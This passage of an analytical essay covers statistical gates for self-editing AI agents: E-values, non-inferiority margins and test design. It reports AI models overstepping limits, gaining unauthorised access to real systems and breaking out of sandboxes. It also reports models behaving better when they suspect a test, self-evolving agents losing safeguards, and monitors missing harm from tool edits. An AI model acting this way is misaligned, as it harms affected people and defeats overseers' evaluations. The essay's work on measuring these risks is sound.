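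A later test gave another null result. *WhyLab Gemini 2.5 Flash Docker Validation* (2026), an anonymous dataset record on the research archive Zenodo, reports that an adaptive form of C2 did not outperform the fixed form across 402 episodes (67 problems, three seeds and two conditions). The record was published to avoid overstating what the filter can do.

The record also describes the test as a comparison of C2 with a baseline. That covers only two of the three conditions (no filter, a fixed filter and an adaptive filter), and it is unclear which two. The only file is 963 bytes of metadata, so the result can't be recalculated. With 201 episodes per condition and success rates between 20% and 50%, an unpaired comparison would have a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points, so the test could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

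WhyLab's negative results don't prove that every gate of this kind will fail. The models were mostly small or old by the standards of late 2026, the tests were few, and the filter ran alongside other components. But the developers' corrections removed the only statistically significant benefit they had reported for the filter with a real language model.

### A gate or a reason to run an experiment

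The main argument for an automatic gate is that a program can calculate all three measures from a log in a fraction of a second, even for an old version that no longer runs. A fixed rule also prevents a developer from accepting weak evidence for a favourite edit. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) observes that people who act on causal analyses want to know how robust the estimates are, beyond what the standard errors show. Frauen and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis to quantify possible bias when the assumptions behind a logged comparison are doubtful.

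However, *Challenges in Statistics* says that using a robustness measure usually requires a direct judgement about how large the biases could plausibly be. Whoever sets a fixed threshold makes that judgement once for all edits, before knowing what else will have changed around the time of each one. A gate can check a list of recent changes, but if the grader is new, the right response is to re-score the outputs, whatever the E-value is.

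Thresholds on these measures also have no guaranteed error rate. ZayxShawn's gate accepts a useless edit at most 5% of the time, provided its paired bets are fair. An E-value threshold of 2 has no such limit, because the share of useless edits that pass depends on how often the task mix, the grader or the outside world changes in the candidate's favour.

Replacing the threshold with a probability can bring the test closer to an error rate. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) starts from a prior, a stated belief about how strong unmeasured confounding tends to be, and calculates the probability that it is strong enough to explain a result. Of the 11 published associations it analysed, the one with the highest E-value (4.25) had a probability of about 0.4%. This probability depends on the prior, so the method still relies on judgement, but it makes that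 judgement explicit.

An agent developer could base the prior on edits that have had both a logged comparison and a randomised one, because the difference between the two shows how biased the logs tend to be. If 3 of 20 such logs had overstated the risk ratio by a factor of 1.35 or more, a new logged gain of that size would deserve little confidence. This calibration would measure confounding, which WhyLab's target of two rejections per run does not. However, it requires experiments, and it fails if the next source of bias is unlike the earlier ones.

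Using the measures to decide what to test avoids most of these difficulties. The developer first checks what else changed with the edit, and re-scores the outputs if the grader changed. The developer then lists likely confounders and compares their strength with the log's result. Language models can help with the list. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* describes models that calculate E-values and suggest unmeasured confounders for a given study. Their suggestions still need checking, because a confounder can sound plausible and have little effect.

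If a likely confounder is strong enough to explain the gain, as task difficulty is in the invented example, the developer runs both versions on the same tasks. The gate shouldn't discard an edit just because its E-value is low, since small real improvements always have low E-values. A high E-value isn't a reason to skip the same-task test, because a sudden large gain may come from a changed grader.

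The experiment is often practical to run. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system that detects harmful changes in an agent's memory, learns from paired replays, repeated runs that differ only in the memory under test. Its accuracy improved most over the first few replays and then levelled off, so it uses three by default. Three replays are too few to judge an edit on one task, but DriftGuard pools replays from many cases to train its detector, and a gate can similarly average over tasks.

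Edits with apparent gains large enough for a threshold to accept also need the fewest tasks to test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 40% to 54%, a randomised comparison needs about 200 tasks per version, compared with about 1,600 for a gain of five points. A threshold therefore saves the least work on the edits it accepts. It is more useful for choosing among edits with small or uncertain gains when a developer can't test them all.

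When the log is the only evidence, an automatic rule does the least damage if the edit is easy to undo, the grader has stayed the same, and the developer understands how tasks were divided between the two versions. Even then, the rule should mark any accepted edit as provisional, so that the agent doesn't treat its gain as established when making later edits.

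## Judging changes in safety

Accepting edits on task scores alone can let through an edit that makes an agent dangerous. For example, an agent might solve more tasks by skipping a confirmation step, and later send a customer's records to the wrong person because it skipped that step. The developer also needs evidence that an edit did no harm. This is harder to get than evidence of a gain because serious failures are rare, so a test with no failures may have been too small to reveal them.

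### What a clean record can show

Suppose an edited agent completes 300 independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the test rules out only rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. At a 1% failure rate, an agent handling 10,000 tasks a day would fail about 100 times a day. In general, if n runs produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure.

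Comparing two versions takes even more data. If an edit doubles the failure rate from 0.5% to 1%, 300 runs of each version will produce an average of 1.5 failures for the old version and 3 for the new one. In about a third of such comparisons, the new version will have no more failures than the old one. Having an 80% chance of detecting the doubling takes about 4,700 runs of each version.

The failure rate also depends on which runs the developer counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The company found three in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of one in 47,000. The fourth was in transcripts that the scan had missed. A search of 481 million transcripts of many kinds found no others as serious, which makes the rate about one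 in 120 million.

Neither figure measures the risk in the situation that led to the incidents. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

In a different cybersecurity test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 35%.

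Developers can get more failures to count by testing agents in situations designed to elicit them. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic evaluation that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what an agent can reach). Each task would be easier with something outside the sandbox. Models fail often enough in this evaluation to be compared, but their failure rates don't apply to ordinary use.

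Even in such a test, zero failures leaves some doubt. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news report, says that Siren covers 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. With several safeguards combined, five models had a misuse rate of 0%. If each model had one independent run per scenario, its true rate in such scenarios could still be almost 0.2%. This upper limit would be higher if scenarios that share a sandbox tend to have the same outcome.

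### Non-inferiority tests

A gate that rejects an edit only if failures rise significantly is easiest to pass with a small test. A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The developer first states a margin m, the largest increase in the failure rate that would be acceptable. The starting assumption is that the edit is at least that harmful:

p_candidate − p_incumbent ≥ m

The gate accepts the edit only if the data rule this out. With a one-sided 5% error rate, the condition is:

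observed difference + 1.645 × standard error < m

In the invented example below, the margin is 1 percentage point and the failure rate rises from 2.0% to 2.6%:

| Runs per version | Failures before and after | p-value of an ordinary test | Upper limit for the increase | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 and 26 | 0.37 | 1.7 points | Not shown |
| 10,000 | 200 and 260 | 0.005 | 0.95 points | Yes |

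With 1,000 runs, the increase isn't significant, but it could easily be larger than the margin. With 10,000 runs, the edit passes despite strong evidence that it does some harm. The margin sets how much harm is acceptable, so the choice of margin matters as much as the test. A margin of zero would require evidence that the edit made the agent safer.

If both versions truly fail 2% of the time, the developer needs about 2,400 runs per version for an 80% chance of passing with a 1-point margin, and about 9,700 with a half-point margin. The formula doesn't work if neither version fails in any run, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the edit would pass with any margin. In that case the developer can use the upper limit of 3/n for the candidate's failure rate, since the increase can't be larger than that rate.

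The tolerated loss in TRUST is also a non-inferiority margin, but Gao and colleagues apply it to the average task score. A margin reasonable for scores may be far too wide for safety. If an agent fails once in 1,000 tasks, a margin of 1 percentage point allows failures to become 11 times as common.

Small losses in safety can also add up. If each edit is allowed to raise the failure rate by 1 percentage point over the previous version, ten edits could raise it by 10 points. Statisticians who work on clinical trials call this problem biocreep. Comparing every candidate with both the current version and the same trusted early version prevents it.

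### Hidden causes that mask harm

A confounder can make a harmful edit look harmless. Suppose a log shows the same failure rate before and after an edit, a risk ratio of 1. The usual E-value for that result is also 1, which doesn't show how strong a confounder would have to be to hide harm. The developer can instead choose a level of harm that matters, such as a doubling of failures, and put 2 into the E-value formula, which gives 3.41. A confounder couldn't hide a doubling if its risk ratios with the edit and with failure were both below 3.41.

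That may sound reassuring, but two ordinary changes can hide the doubling together. In another invented example, the incumbent fails on 1% of easy tasks and 5% of hard ones, and an edit doubles both rates. As before, easy tasks rise from 30% to 58% of the work:

| | Failures on easy tasks | Failures on hard tasks | True total | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent, 10,000 tasks | 30 of 3,000 | 350 of 7,000 | 380 | 380 |
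| Candidate, 10,000 tasks | 116 of 5,800 | 420 of 4,200 | 536 | 380 |

The easier mix reduces the apparent increase from 100% to 41%. A new, more lenient grader then misses 156 of the candidate's 536 failures (29%), which hides the rest of the increase.

A developer who checked only task difficulty would correctly conclude that it couldn't hide a doubling. Hard tasks were 1.67 times as common under the incumbent and five times as likely to end in failure, which gives a bounding factor of 1.47, below the 2 required. To detect the grader's contribution, the developer would also have to re-score stored outputs.

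If a developer gives a new version only low-risk work when first releasing it, its failure rate will look good whether or not the edit was safe. The developer should compare the new version with the old one on the same low-risk work, then test both on riskier tasks before expanding the release.

### Agents that suspect a test

Running both versions on the same tasks with the same grader removes these problems, but an agent may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. An edit could then improve the agent's test results without changing how it behaves in actual use.

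*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in tests with weakened sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, so it may have behaved better partly because it suspected a test. Anthropic trained both models, so neither is an example of an agent editing itself, but a safety improvement after a self-edit could be hard to interpret for the same reason.

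Suspicion of being tested could explain the whole drop only if Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in at least 92% of the scenarios (1 − 3.1/39). This assumes that the two models break out equally often when they don't suspect a test. The required share is exactly 92% if Mythos 5 never suspected a test and neither model ever breaks out when it suspects one. If Mythos 5 was sometimes suspicious, or if suspicious models sometimes break out, the required share is higher.

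*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses some evidence on how often suspicion affects behaviour, from a behavioural audit in which Anthropic examined the models' internal states. A judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The audit used different scenarios from the sandbox tests, so these percentages can't settle whether suspicion reached 92% in those tests. cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic reports how common this awareness is but gives little or no estimate of how it changes the model's behaviour.

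Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about whether later models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

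Comparing only the runs in which neither version voiced suspicion wouldn't solve the problem. The edit may have changed how often the agent becomes suspicious, or how often it mentions it, so the remaining runs may no longer be comparable. A better design varies the signs of a test at random. An evaluator could give both versions the same tasks, some with obvious signs such as placeholder names and some that closely resemble real work. Invented failure rates might be:

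| | Obvious signs of a test | Resembles real work |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 10% | 12% |
| Candidate | 2% | 12% |

The edit lowered the failure rate by 8 points on obvious tests but did not lower it on the others. A gate that used only obvious tests would wrongly count the edit as a safety improvement.

The design fails if the agent recognises both kinds of test. In one experiment, AISI found that an agent could use the nature of its deployment and what it knew about AISI's work to work out that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. An agent with lasting memory could get better at this if it keeps notes from earlier tests, so evaluators should delete those notes afterwards.

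### Safety before and after self-improvement

A few studies have measured whether agents become less safe as they improve themselves. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested four models that had trained on data they generated themselves. Their rates of safe responses fell on all three general safety benchmarks, by 2.7 to 11.6 percentage points. The two coding models also refused fewer requests for risky code. One model's refusal rate fell from 31.3% to 0.6%, and the other's fell from 32.5% to 5.0%.

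The benchmarks were the same before and after training, so a change in the task mix can't explain the declines, and twelve declines out of twelve are unlikely to be noise. The evidence is less clear for another agent that operates a computer. Its rate of unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%, but the two versions may not have been scored on the same tasks. On phishing websites, for example, the rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4%, which would fit unsafe actions in 2 of 11 tasks before and 5 of 7 after.

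*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) isolates the effect of memory by keeping the underlying model fixed and changing only the agent's stored experience. In simulated homes, the agents learn from harmless tasks and then face a separate set of harmful instructions, so they can't have learned the test answers. GPT-4o grades the results. Another control could give the agent irrelevant notes as long as its stored experience, to check whether any long addition to the prompt weakens its safeguards.

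*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that can edit itself with a paired agent that can't. Both act as a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. The self-editing agent may change its instructions, memory procedures or tools while it does ordinary tasks. The researchers then switch off self-editing and give both agents the same safety tests. Every test has a safe solution, and the agents never see their safety scores.

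Across three models, the self-editing agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the paired agents failed none. One agent had built a tool that hid sensitive details only on request instead of by default. The self-editing agents completed 47.2% of the test tasks, compared with 35.7% for the paired agents.

The unedited agent's zero failures are misleading because of how Das and colleagues chose the tests. They kept only tests that the unedited agent had first completed safely, then rewrote them to find cases where the edited agent failed and the unedited one didn't. This is a good way to find out what can go wrong, but it exaggerates the difference between the agents. The unedited agent might fail some of the same tests if it ran them again.

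A fairer comparison covers every version of the tests that the search produced. The self-editing agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and the unedited agents failed 833 (24.2%), a risk ratio of 1.33. Das and colleagues report a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻²³ for the paired results, but many attempts used revisions of the same test, so the p-value overstates the evidence. The search also specifically targeted failures by the self-editing agents, which probably still inflates the gap.

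The study is evidence that self-editing can make an agent less safe even when nobody attacks it. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use or which edits were responsible. A language model judged whether each failure could be traced to an earlier edit. Das and colleagues say that showing a particular edit was responsible would require comparing the agent with one that differs only in that edit.

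### Weighing the two mistakes

A gate can wrongly accept a harmful edit or wrongly reject a useful one. Let p be the probability that an edit is harmful, H the loss from accepting it if it is, and B the benefit lost by rejecting it if it isn't. Accepting the edit is better on average if p × H < (1 − p) × B, which means:

p < B / (B + H)

If accepting a harmful edit is 50 times as bad as rejecting a useful one, the overseer should accept an edit only if its chance of being harmful is below about 2%. Rejecting an edit can also be dangerous, for instance if the edit repairs a security flaw.

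Similar reasoning gives a starting point for the margin. Suppose an edit raises the success rate by 5 percentage points, and one unsafe act cancels the benefit of 100 solved tasks. The edit then does as much harm as good if it raises the rate of unsafe acts by 5/100, or 0.05, percentage points. If both versions commit an unsafe act once in 1,000 tasks, a non-inferiority test with that margin needs about 49,000 runs per version for an 80% chance of passing.

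Most developers can't run that many tests for every edit, but they can reduce H by releasing the edit to a few users first, keeping the old version ready to restore, and requiring human approval for payments and deletions. They can also monitor the agent's reasoning. A monitor that Das and colleagues built for one model caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that came from edits to instructions or memory, but only 55% of those from edits to tools and skills, where the reasoning can look harmless even though the tool causes harm. Edits to tools therefore need stricter testing before release.

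The margin also depends on whose losses count. A developer gains from a more capable agent, while the agent's users, or strangers whose data it handles, may suffer most of the harm. The developer knows the system best and can propose a margin, but someone who answers to the people at risk should approve it. That could be a safety team with the power to block a release if the agent is internal to a company, though a regulator would be more suitable if the agent can harm the public.

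Developers currently decide mostly for themselves. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to contribute to technical standards but isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers.

Whoever chooses the margin should publish it before the test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a threshold for biological risk, but complained that it was unclear what result would have. A wider margin would let more of a self-editing agent's changes through, which is another reason to fix the margin early and store it where the agent can't change it.
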